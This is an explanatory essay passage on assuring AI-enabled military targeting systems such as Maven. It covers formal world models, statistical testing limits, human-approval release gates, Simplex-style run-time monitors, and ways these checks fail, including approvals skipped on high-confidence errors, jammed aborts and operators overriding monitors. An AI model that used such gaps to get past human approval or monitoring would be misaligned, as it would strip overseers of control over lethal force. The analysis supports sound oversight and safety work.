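Rerunning a verifier may take only minutes, but repeating the field tests and learning what kinds of mistakes the new version makes both take longer. If an enemy keeps changing its camouflage, the army has a reason to release updates before the testers and analysts have finished.

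### Guaranteed safe AI

One response to all these gaps is to make the proof cover the system's surroundings too. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Reluplex co-creator Clark Barrett, call this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Ordinary network verification only relates inputs to outputs, such as pixels to labels, but a proof that includes a world model could relate inputs to outcomes, such as whether a missile hits a person.

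Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 covers models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 covers models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. For a self-driving car, engineers would model the vehicle, the road, the weather and other road users. Monitors would check the model's assumptions during the journey, and a simpler backup system would take over if an assumption failed.

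They also give a formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a drone that takes one step per second, with ε = 0.0001, this guarantees about 97% for a five-minute flight but only 70% for an hour. Somebody has to estimate ε, and on a battlefield the enemy is trying to increase it.

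Andrew Dickson objects to these proposals on the grounds that no adequate model of the physical world exists. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and Dickson thinks that proving how a machine will behave among people would require far better models, and far more data about starting conditions, than science can supply. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the builders of a world model would still have to show that it matches reality.

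Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to both. Ammann argues that a world model must be sound but need not be complete, so everything in it must be true but it can leave much unspecified. For example, a model might include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. Dickson had argued that nobody could tell whether a new virus was harmful without simulating an entire human body. Ammann answers that it would be enough to reject any virus with a protein that could let it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann adds that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least requires people to write them down.

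The reply works well for some of what a weapon does. Suppose a drone must stay inside a boundary. It flies at no more than 30 metres per second over the ground, checks its position every two seconds, knows that position to within 15 metres, and needs at most 100 metres to turn round. It can travel 60 metres between checks, so it will never cross the boundary if it turns back whenever its measured distance from it is below 175 metres (60 + 100 + 15). The proof doesn't require a weather forecast or knowledge of what is in the wood. It does depend on the 15-metre limit on position error, which an enemy could invalidate by jamming the navigation signal.

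This method is much less suited to identification. If a person is holding a long object at the edge of a village, a sound model has to allow that the person may be protected. A weapon proven never to harm a protected person would therefore again have to hold fire on almost everyone. Losing some gene therapies may be acceptable if it keeps people safe from viruses, but few armies would want such a weapon.

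Self-driving cars partly avoid this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole vehicle even when they can't specify correct object detection. A car should avoid any obstacle, whatever it is, but a weapon is supposed to hit some objects and spare others, so its safety rule has to depend on what each object is.

Ammann accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people, and recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids. ARIA, the British agency that funds the research programme, announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would widen its focus to include verifying software and hardware, with a provably correct firewall as the leading test case. Dalrymple, who has since left the programme, described its work on world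 models as "all theory" in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, and expected useful tools at the end of 2027. Dalrymple thought safety cases were possible for narrow uses in which people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard.

Dickson's objection is therefore too sweeping for flight paths and boundaries, where rough but sound models may be enough, but it seems right for identifying people, at least for now. AI will probably make world models much quicker to build. But a model of the village still needs evidence about who is standing in it, and the drone gets that evidence from the same camera and classifier that the proof was supposed to check.

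## Can testing supply the assurance that proof cannot?

Testers can work without a formal definition of a missile launcher, as long as they have pictures, or vehicles parked on a range, that they can already identify correctly. They can also test the whole system at once, including the camera, the chip and the person at the screen. Testing gives an estimate of how often the system fails, which is weaker than a proof but covers much more of the system. This estimate can contribute to assurance, which is justified confidence, based on proof, testing and analysis together, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. How much it contributes depends on how rare failures have to be and how closely the test conditions resemble those of war.

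### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the launcher-finder gets through n trials without a mistake. Assume that every trial has the same unknown probability p of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

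p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 perfect trials, they can say the rate is below 1%. To say that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 perfect trials, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still pass the 30,000-trial test about one time in 20.

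Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Maven Smart System went from processing up to about 1,000 targets a day to up to 5,000 once it included language models. At 5,000 a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means one mistake every two days on average.

### One failure in a billion

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. One copy would take more than a million years to fail on average, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of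 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it is found and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. As with duplicate sensors, this helps greatly only if the failures are independent. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found many more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Neural networks that learned from the same photographs may well share mistakes too.

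Systems that make few decisions in service but can run through many in a test are an exception. If a system makes one decision a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the million years shrink to 16 months. An image classifier might qualify because it can process millions of stored pictures, but Butler and Finelli point out that somebody has to establish whether each answer is correct, which may take much longer than running the program.

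Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Armies don't need a system that finds launchers in pictures to fail as rarely as once in a billion pictures, so many tests can still be useful within this limit. But the limit does mean that a supplier who advertises near-perfect targeting can't have established that claim by testing.

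### Why one accuracy figure says little

Suppose a drone observes 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are lawful targets. Its software detects 90% of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles. It therefore nominates 90 lawful targets and 495 other vehicles. The share of nominations that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. An officer who approved every nomination would order more than five wrong attacks for each right one.

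The same software does much better where lawful targets are common:

| Lawful targets among 10,000 vehicles | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Positive predictive value | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 95.0% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles the software labels correctly, rises slightly as the nominations get worse. With 100 lawful targets, a program that never nominated anything would be 99% accurate.

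The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI, requires test plans to include accuracy, recall (the share of real targets found) and precision (also called positive predictive value). Precision measured on a test set applies only to the mix of vehicles in that set. When half the test vehicles are launchers, the developer can truthfully report 95% precision, but the army that buys the software may get 15% if launchers are much rarer in the field.

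To make 90% of nominations correct when only one vehicle in 100 is a target, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate requires testing about 3,000 civilian vehicles with no false alarms. An army can run such a test, but the result holds only if the vehicles are typical of those the drone will encounter and the trials are independent.

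### Thirty thousand frames may be two hundred trials

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes. If the software recognises a launcher in one frame, it will almost certainly recognise it in the next, so the second frame adds little evidence. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of frames by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of frames in each clip and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the results within a clip are. With 100 clips of 300 frames and a ρ of 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth about 200 independent trials. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1.5% instead of 1 in 10,000.

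The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. If netting hides launchers from the software, the enemy will use more of it, and last month's failure rate will be lower than the current one.

Simulation can cover some conditions that testers can't stage. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, states that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible" and calls for simulations that testers have checked against physical results. AI can easily produce 30,000 simulated pictures. But if neither the detector's designers nor the simulator's considered families fleeing with mattresses tied to their car roofs, no simulated test will show how the detector would classify them.

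DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it reported for the year, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The problems included poor simulations, too little data and some test plans that hardly covered arctic and tropical conditions. These figures cover weapons and military systems of every kind, so they don't show whether testing is better or worse for AI than for other systems. None of the report's chapters on individual programmes is about Maven.

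Combat produces plenty of cases, but often no record of what each target really was. Testers on a range know which vehicle is the launcher. After a strike, analysts may see only a burnt wreck, and they may never learn who was inside. If an officer rejects a nominated target, or the software ignores a vehicle, there may be no later evidence of what the target was. It may therefore be impossible to calculate the error rate, even though the number of targets struck is easy to report.

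### Military target recognition outside the test

Published figures on military recognition systems are scattered and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cited a report that Maven's first algorithm was about 80% accurate a week into combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes early detections that were wrong more than half the time. These accounts could both be true, because a detector can name 80% of real objects correctly and still produce more false detections than true ones, as the base-rate example shows. Kraus also says that during one raid the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

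The models performed much worse when the surroundings changed. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. In figures published in 2024, army analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow.

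The military could repair some of this quickly. In the conversation *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the team supporting Ukraine gathered new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, after which the algorithms began to find Russian tanks. Fast retraining is an advantage, but each new version resets the count of failure-free trials to zero, and the military has only just begun to collect the most relevant test images.

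A network's confidence scores mean little until somebody has checked them against the right answers, because they may stay high when its accuracy falls. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that worked well on pictures of a missile taken at a slant. When the Air Force gave it pictures of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence scores implied 90%.

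These examples are mostly several years old, and current detectors are almost certainly better, though it is hard to tell from public evidence by how much. In a conversation with Bateman, Manson reported in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the autonomous drones the Pentagon was developing. Algorithms fed pictures of Chinese warships could sometimes recognise a destroyer, but the military had trouble fitting them to different drones. Manson also argued that a public debate needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't.

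Methods for testing AI were immature until recently. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study that the US Air Force requested, found that the service tested AI through largely ad hoc processes. Its third chapter, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, calls it "a certainty" that deployed models will encounter conditions missing from their training data. The chapter recommends continuous testing and retraining in place of the traditional sequence, in which a weapon passes its tests and then enters service.

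The Pentagon's 2024 manual filled part of this gap. Under the manual, testers should keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, and their tests should include unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attacks. But the Department of Defense excluded generative AI from the manual until methods for testing it mature. The procedures therefore apply to Maven's image detectors but not to a language model that summarises their output.

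### Assurance cases

One way to use imperfect tests is to state exactly what they support. An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the launcher-finder, the main claim might be that at least 90% of its nominations in a certain valley this month will be launchers. That would follow from three smaller claims:

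- at least one vehicle in 20 in the valley is a launcher, according to other intelligence
- the software finds at least 90% of launchers, according to tests on withheld pictures
- the software flags at most 0.5% of other vehicles, according to the same tests

A reviewer can now challenge each claim separately. If refugees arrive and launchers become one vehicle in 100, the share of correct nominations falls to about 65%, even though the software has not changed. The same argument can include proofs, such as a proof that the drone will stay inside the valley.

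An assurance case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An army that has already decided to field a targeting system may be tempted to assume the system is safe when it prepares its own case.

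### Monitoring after fielding

Armies can keep measuring a system once it is in use. The manual calls for a monitoring plan, timely detection of changes in the data, and ways to switch a system off or return to an earlier version. Monitoring works best for detecting large increases in the error rate. If 90% of nominations should be correct, analysts who check 50 will expect about five errors, so 20 would be a clear warning. But they would need to check tens of thousands of cases to notice a failure rate rising from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

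Warnings from monitoring can also come too late. At the pace of the US campaign in Iran, a warning that took even one day could come after hundreds of strikes. It is safer to run new software in the background first. Nobody acts on its nominations, but analysts compare them with their own conclusions. The army can then see how the software performs in real conditions without risking an attack based on its output, although the analysts may also be wrong.

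### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces a network's single answer with a set of possible answers and controls how often the set leaves out the right one. It needs no assumptions about how the network works. For a 90% guarantee, it could go as follows:

1. Collect 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on.
2. For each picture, compute a score of 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label.
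3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new picture, list every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, and the network gives a new picture probabilities of 0.55 for "launcher", 0.35 for "crane" and 0.10 for "lorry". The answer is "launcher or crane". This is more useful to an analyst than "launcher" alone because it shows which mistake to check for.

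The 90% is an average over all pictures. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the method could omit "launcher" from its answer for every real launcher and still meet its guarantee. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each class. Separate cut-offs still don't guarantee that 90% of the vehicles labelled "launcher" are launchers, because that share depends on how common launchers are.

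The guarantee also fails if the new pictures differ from the labelled ones. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a version that adjusts to such changes by widening its answers after mistakes and narrowing them after successes. This version needs the correct label after each prediction, which is often unavailable in war.

### Narrowing the use to fit the tests

Commanders can also restrict a weapon to conditions in which its known errors do less harm. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for one. He suggests flying it only at night, when the buses are probably empty, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, and fitting a smaller warhead in towns.

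Trumbull's limits replace a claim about a neural network with a claim about where buses are at night, which a commander can investigate. They don't make the software better at recognising buses, and the new claim could be wrong too, since people fleeing a city may leave in school buses after dark. The one-in-ten figure also has to come from a large test. If the drone had misidentified two buses out of only 20, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 28%.

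Narrow uses also make errors easier for people to notice. In *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), Air Force official Luke Cropsey argues that when AI does a limited job, operators still have a good idea of what the results should look like and can question them.

Restricting the area can help even more by changing the base rate. Manson describes an argument she has heard that less accurate algorithms would be tolerable in a naval war because civilian ships would have had time to leave, so almost everything still in the zone would be hostile. In the table above, increasing the proportion of lawful targets from one in 100 to one in two raises the share of correct nominations from 15% to 95% with the same software. The military would still have to know that the civilians had left and where its own ships were, and no test of the software can establish either.

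Such a limit is much harder to find in a town. Military and civilian vehicles use the same streets, the mix changes from day to day, and an enemy who learns that the drones avoid schools can park beside one.

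## How do recommend-not-execute designs work, and what can be proved about them?

Target-finding software will nominate some wrong targets, however well an army tests it. Most armies try to keep these errors from leading to wrong strikes by denying the software the power to fire. In a recommend-not-execute design, the learned system can propose an attack but cannot start one without human authorisation. The rule "no strike without approval" is implemented in ordinary software, where engineers can prove that it holds. The proof does not show that a person was right to approve a strike.

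### From detection to launch in Maven

Public accounts of the Maven Smart System come from demonstrations, exercises and interviews, and they describe different versions of it. Fewer such accounts may appear in future. The Pentagon's AI office took over Maven earlier in the year, and President Trump later ordered the office rebranded. Experts then urged it to keep telling the public as much as before, Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

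Maven shows the user a map with a yellow box around each object that an image detector has labelled as a possible target, and blue outlines around friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones. Analysts review the labels. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. When a user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft or launchers that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds that the ranking also accounts for their weapons and the location of friendly personnel.

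The most detailed description of what an operator can change is in *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for a target-management product from Palantir, Maven's maker. Each target moves across a board whose columns stand for stages, from identification to damage assessment. Authorised users can edit a target's location or link it to an object's live position, attach photographs and documents, and set the approvals that a sensitive target needs. The software logs changes, can display entries from a no-strike list, and shows each user only the stages for their role. An imagery analyst might see "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval" but nothing later. The brochure describes the product in general, and US forces may have configured Maven differently.

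Accounts of who approves a strike are vaguer. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, describes software that passes a strike request to the chain of command for approval. In the demonstrations CSIS describes, a user chooses a weapon and then orders the strike from the same screen. Both accounts could be accurate, since commanders can delegate their authority, but outsiders can't tell from them how many people must agree to a strike or how senior those people are.

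Once someone approves, the remaining steps can be quick. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that Maven then automatically sends target data and fire orders to artillery units. It can do this through AFATDS, the program the US Army and Marine Corps use to control their guns and rocket launchers. A five-person artillery team in Qatar worked this way. People validated Maven's detections, and AFATDS turned the confirmed ones into fire missions (Lyddane, *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The launcher's crew then has to fire.

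For aircraft, the final approval step can be even shorter. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* relays an example from a Palantir representative in which the company's software sends a message over a military data link directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot confirms the attack by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Rozouvan that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. The customer therefore partly decides how much human involvement the software requires.

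Automatic transfer removes a source of mistakes. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that mixed-up versions of spreadsheets and slides can lead to strikes on civilians or friendly troops. But automatic transfer may also remove people who would have noticed something odd while copying the data.

Some officers would cut the earlier checks further. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a controller that compares the AI's confidence at each stage with the commander's tolerance for risk, and requires a human check only where the two don't match. A person would always give the final authorisation. This addresses a real problem, because satellites could produce thousands of detections in a short time, and each would have to wait for an analyst. But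 the design depends on confidence scores, which can stay high when a network is wrong. The controller would then skip the human check on high-confidence mistakes, and the final approver would be the first person to look at them.

### Consent, veto and advance approval

People can authorise force in several ways. Under consent, the system attacks each target only after a person approves it. Under a veto, the system announces a target and attacks after a fixed delay unless somebody stops it. Under advance approval, a commander approves a class of targets within a bounded area and period, and the weapon later attacks any target it finds that fits.

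| | Consent | Veto | Advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before release | approval of this target | a set delay with no abort | a match with the approved class, area and period |
| If the operator is busy | the target waits | the strike goes ahead | no effect |
| If the radio link fails | no strike | a strike, unless the design requires a working link | a strike |
| What the person has seen | the nomination | perhaps the warning | the plan, but not the target |

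The difference between consent and veto matters most when the operator has too much to do. Suppose 12 nominations arrive at once and the veto period is 30 seconds. One operator has two and a half seconds to review each, and the system attacks every target they don't reach. If the design required consent, those targets would stay on the list, waiting for approval.

A veto makes more sense when waiting is the greater danger. In its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense allowed human-supervised systems to defend manned bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that were too fast or too numerous, but not to select people as targets. An incoming missile is easier to recognise than a fighter in a village, and a mistake is less likely to kill a civilian, though it could still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

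The same weapon can operate under more than one of these arrangements, as the Patriot does. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target.

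Consent can also take the form of advance approval. Under current US policy, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, so an operator may approve tanks without having looked at each one. Just Security notes that the policy doesn't make clear how tightly bounded a group must be.

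### The release property

For a weapon that needs consent, the main requirement is that nobody can release weapon w at target t unless an authorised person approved t, on unchanged data, within the last T seconds, with no abort since. As a formula:

∀w, t, τ: Release(w, t, τ) → ∃p, σ: σ < τ ∧ τ − σ ≤ T ∧ Authorised(p, t, σ) ∧ Approve(p, t, σ) ∧ D(t, τ) = D(t, σ) ∧ ¬∃ρ: (σ < ρ ≤ τ ∧ Abort(t, ρ))

Here ∀ means "for every", → means "only if", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The weapon is released at time τ, person p gave the approval at time σ, and D(t, τ) is the data record for the target at time τ. If T is 300 seconds, an approval given at 12:00 permits a release at 12:04 but not at 12:06. If someone edits the coordinates at 12:02, a release at 12:04 needs a new approval.

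Writing the rule out exposes two gaps. The weapon w appears only on the left of the arrow, so the aircraft could drop a large bomb after an officer approved a small one. The formula also lets a single approval cover any number of releases within the five minutes. An engineer can fix both by including the weapon in the data record and allowing each approval to be used only once.

A small program between the targeting software and the weapon could enforce the corrected rule. This gate starts with no stored approvals and handles three kinds of message:

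1. **Approval.** If the digital signature belongs to someone with authority over this target, store a copy of the data record and the time.
2. **Abort.** Delete any stored approval for this target.
3. **Request to release.** If there is a stored approval no more than T seconds old, and its record matches the current one bit for bit, delete the approval and send the release signal. Otherwise, refuse.

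The proof uses an invariant, as the proof of the seL4 kernel does. Whenever the gate holds an approval, an authorised person gave it at the stored time, on the stored record, and no abort has arrived since. This is true at the start because the gate holds no approval. An approval message keeps it true because the gate checks the signature before storing anything. Abort and release messages only delete approvals, so they can't make it false. The gate sends a release signal only in response to a release message, after checking the age of the approval and that the records match, and those two checks establish the rest of the formula.

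The proof covers every possible sequence of messages in three short cases, because the gate does not interpret the image. It compares two records bit by bit, which is the same operation for a thumbnail as for an hour of video, and the verifier has no undecided ReLUs to split into cases. Even if the detector labelled every lorry a launcher, or an intruder rewrote the priority list, the proof would hold and the gate would still not release a weapon without an approval.

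The proof assumes that the clock is right and that nobody has stolen an officer's signing key. It also assumes that the screen displays the same record that the gate stores, because otherwise the officer would approve one thing and sign another. Finally, it assumes that the gate is the only route to the weapon, the kind of separation that seL4 provided on the Little Bird helicopter.

No public evidence indicates that anyone has proved this property for Maven or AFATDS, which are probably too large to verify as whole programs. A separate gate would also help because the software around it keeps changing. According to the U.S. Army, only AFATDS could send a real fire mission to guns and launchers until May 2025, when its intended successor sent one to a rocket launcher in a test that fired no rocket. The mission passed through three programs on the way. With a verified gate at the end of the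 chain, the Army could replace any of the three without repeating the proof.

### What a valid approval leaves open

The formula does not describe what the target is, so an approved strike on a school bus satisfies it as well as an approved strike on a launcher. A release gate that checks for correct authority and unchanged data will also allow a strike if the data were wrong to begin with. It would have allowed one in Afghanistan in December 2001, when an American air controller changed the battery in a GPS device, which then displayed its own position instead of the target's. The controller passed on those coordinates, and the bomb killed three American soldiers as well as Afghan allies, as Vernon Loeb reported in the *Washington Post* the following year.

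The formula doesn't require the person to have examined anything either. The gate receives the same message whether an officer studies the images for ten minutes or presses the button without looking. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. The 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell that used Maven had about 20 people. At that rate, if all 20 did nothing but judge targets, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

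How much the approval step reduces harm depends on how many errors people catch. In the earlier example, the software nominated 90 lawful targets and 495 other vehicles. An officer who approved all 90 lawful targets and caught nine out of ten mistakes would still order about 50 wrong strikes, though that is far fewer than 495. No proof about the approval step can establish that an officer will catch nine out of ten mistakes.

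Engineers could add conditions that a gate can check, for example that the image stayed open for 20 seconds or that two people signed. These would rule out some careless approvals, but someone can leave an image open while reading something else, and the second signatory may trust the first. Some interface changes improve people's checking, though only experiments can show which.

Requiring "unchanged data" also doesn't ensure that the scene is unchanged. Suppose a satellite picture is 40 minutes old when the officer approves the strike, T is five minutes, and the missile flies for three. The missile can land up to 48 minutes after the satellite took the picture, and a family may have arrived in the meantime. The designer can add a limit on the age of the evidence, which a gate can enforce as easily as the limit on the age of the approval. Palantir's brochure mentions alerts about how quickly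 intelligence goes out of date, but an alert leaves the decision to a person who may be in a hurry.

Choosing which data to include in the record is harder when the target moves. If the record includes the launcher's live position, every update cancels the approval and the army may never get to fire. If the record leaves the position out, the approval stays valid even when the launcher parks beside a school. A compromise would be to let the position change by up to 50 metres without cancelling the approval, but in a town a move of that distance can make a lawful strike unlawful.

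### Monitors with a trusted fallback

A gate checks whether somebody gave permission, while a run-time monitor checks what the system is about to do and blocks or replaces any output that breaks a rule. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the standard design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify with a simple fallback controller that engineers trust. A monitor watches the system and switches to the fallback while the fallback can still work.

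Let S be the set of safe states, and let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system inside S indefinitely. At each check, the monitor computes every state the system could reach before the next check if it followed the complex controller. If all of them lie in R, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise, the fallback takes over. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves S, whatever the complex controller commands. The safety proof requires a model of the vehicle and of the fallback, but it requires no analysis of the neural network. The earlier rule for keeping a drone inside a boundary has this form, with turning back as the fallback.

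The US Air Force has used a very similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre, and hands the aircraft back. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots in all.

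In this case, the unverified controller is the human pilot. The designers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions, so the system waits until almost the last moment to intervene. Pilots fly low on purpose, and many would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them. A commander who sees a weapon monitor block several strikes that seem lawful will likewise want to override it.

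Collision avoidance is also unusually well suited to a monitor. Hills don't move, so the Air Force could map them in advance, and climbing is nearly always safe. Johnson (2024), in *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, describes monitors for a less predictable setting, an underwater vehicle whose learned components interpret sonar. The monitor repeatedly computes where the vehicle could go, both in normal operation and with degraded control after a thruster fails, and checks those positions against obstacles and a boundary. It has to finish before the vehicle reaches those positions, so it first computes a rough bound and tightens it if there is time. In the boundary demonstration, Johnson's team allowed for errors of only 0.025% in position, speed and heading, and jamming could cause much larger errors.

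### Limits that a monitor can enforce

A weapon monitor can enforce several of the limits that an engineer can write exactly. Each requires some care about what the program should measure:

| Limit | Check before release | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Area | the aim point is at least e metres inside the boundary | e must cover both navigation error and how far the weapon may miss |
| Time | release time plus flight time is before the deadline | a weapon released in time can land too late |
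| Protected sites | the aim point is at least d + e metres from every listed site | a larger warhead needs a larger d |
| Number of shots | fewer than n weapons have been released | drones that share a limit must share a count |

The limit on shots is easy to enforce for one launcher but harder for a swarm. If ten drones share a limit of six shots but each keeps its own count, they could fire 60. To enforce the limit without a radio link, the commander would have to give one shot each to six of the drones before take-off. The other four couldn't fire, even if they were the only ones to reach the target.

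Armies already use some checks of this kind. AFATDS can test whether a fire mission violates the boundaries that planners have drawn to protect troops, aircraft, infrastructure and religious sites. Lowrance and colleagues report that leaders usually still confirm the result with airspace managers, probably because they doubt that the program has the latest information. Their caution seems sensible, because even a program proved to compare every mission with every boundary in its data can't detect a violation of a boundary that is missing from the data.

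A rule such as "do not fire if anyone is within 50 metres" makes the monitor depend on learned perception, as Arkin's ethical governor did. Engineers can make the detector more cautious, so that it misses fewer people, but the monitor will then block more lawful strikes. The option to make this trade is an advantage of a monitor that can only block strikes, though the extra blocked strikes bring back the temptation to switch it off.

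Simplex also needs a safe fallback, which may not exist. In a planned strike on a launcher in a wood, the weapon can usually hold fire, and the worst result is a missed opportunity. When a ship has a few seconds to respond to an apparent missile, holding fire may mean losing the crew, but firing may kill the passengers of a misidentified aircraft. In the proof, R is then empty, because neither action is sure to keep the system in a safe state. The same problem can arise after launch. Some missiles can turn away towards empty ground if an operator calls off the strike, but in a town there may be no empty ground within reach.

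### When communications fail

Radio links are unreliable in war. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the US directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among possible causes of failure. A gate on board a drone can check the condition "no abort since" only against the aborts it has received. If the officer presses "abort" and jamming blocks the message, the gate will release the weapon, and the proof will still be valid because it covers only received messages.

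Engineers can strengthen the guarantee by having the control station send a status message several times a second. Every message sent after an abort includes that abort. The gate releases a weapon only if it has a message sent within the last two seconds that contains no abort. An abort therefore blocks any release attempted more than two seconds later, because every message recent enough to count would include it. If the link fails completely, the gate locks within two seconds. The guarantee requires accurate clocks at both ends and signatures that an enemy can't forge.

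The drawback is that an enemy can now disable the weapon with a jammer, so armies that expect jamming want drones that carry on without a link. The Department of Defense's 2012 policy barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost communications from selecting and engaging any target an authorised operator hadn't already selected. A drone could still continue towards a target chosen before the link failed, as some versions of the Switchblade 600 could do. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, according to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups, and the drones could then adjust their flight, identify and prioritise targets and detonate without a signal.

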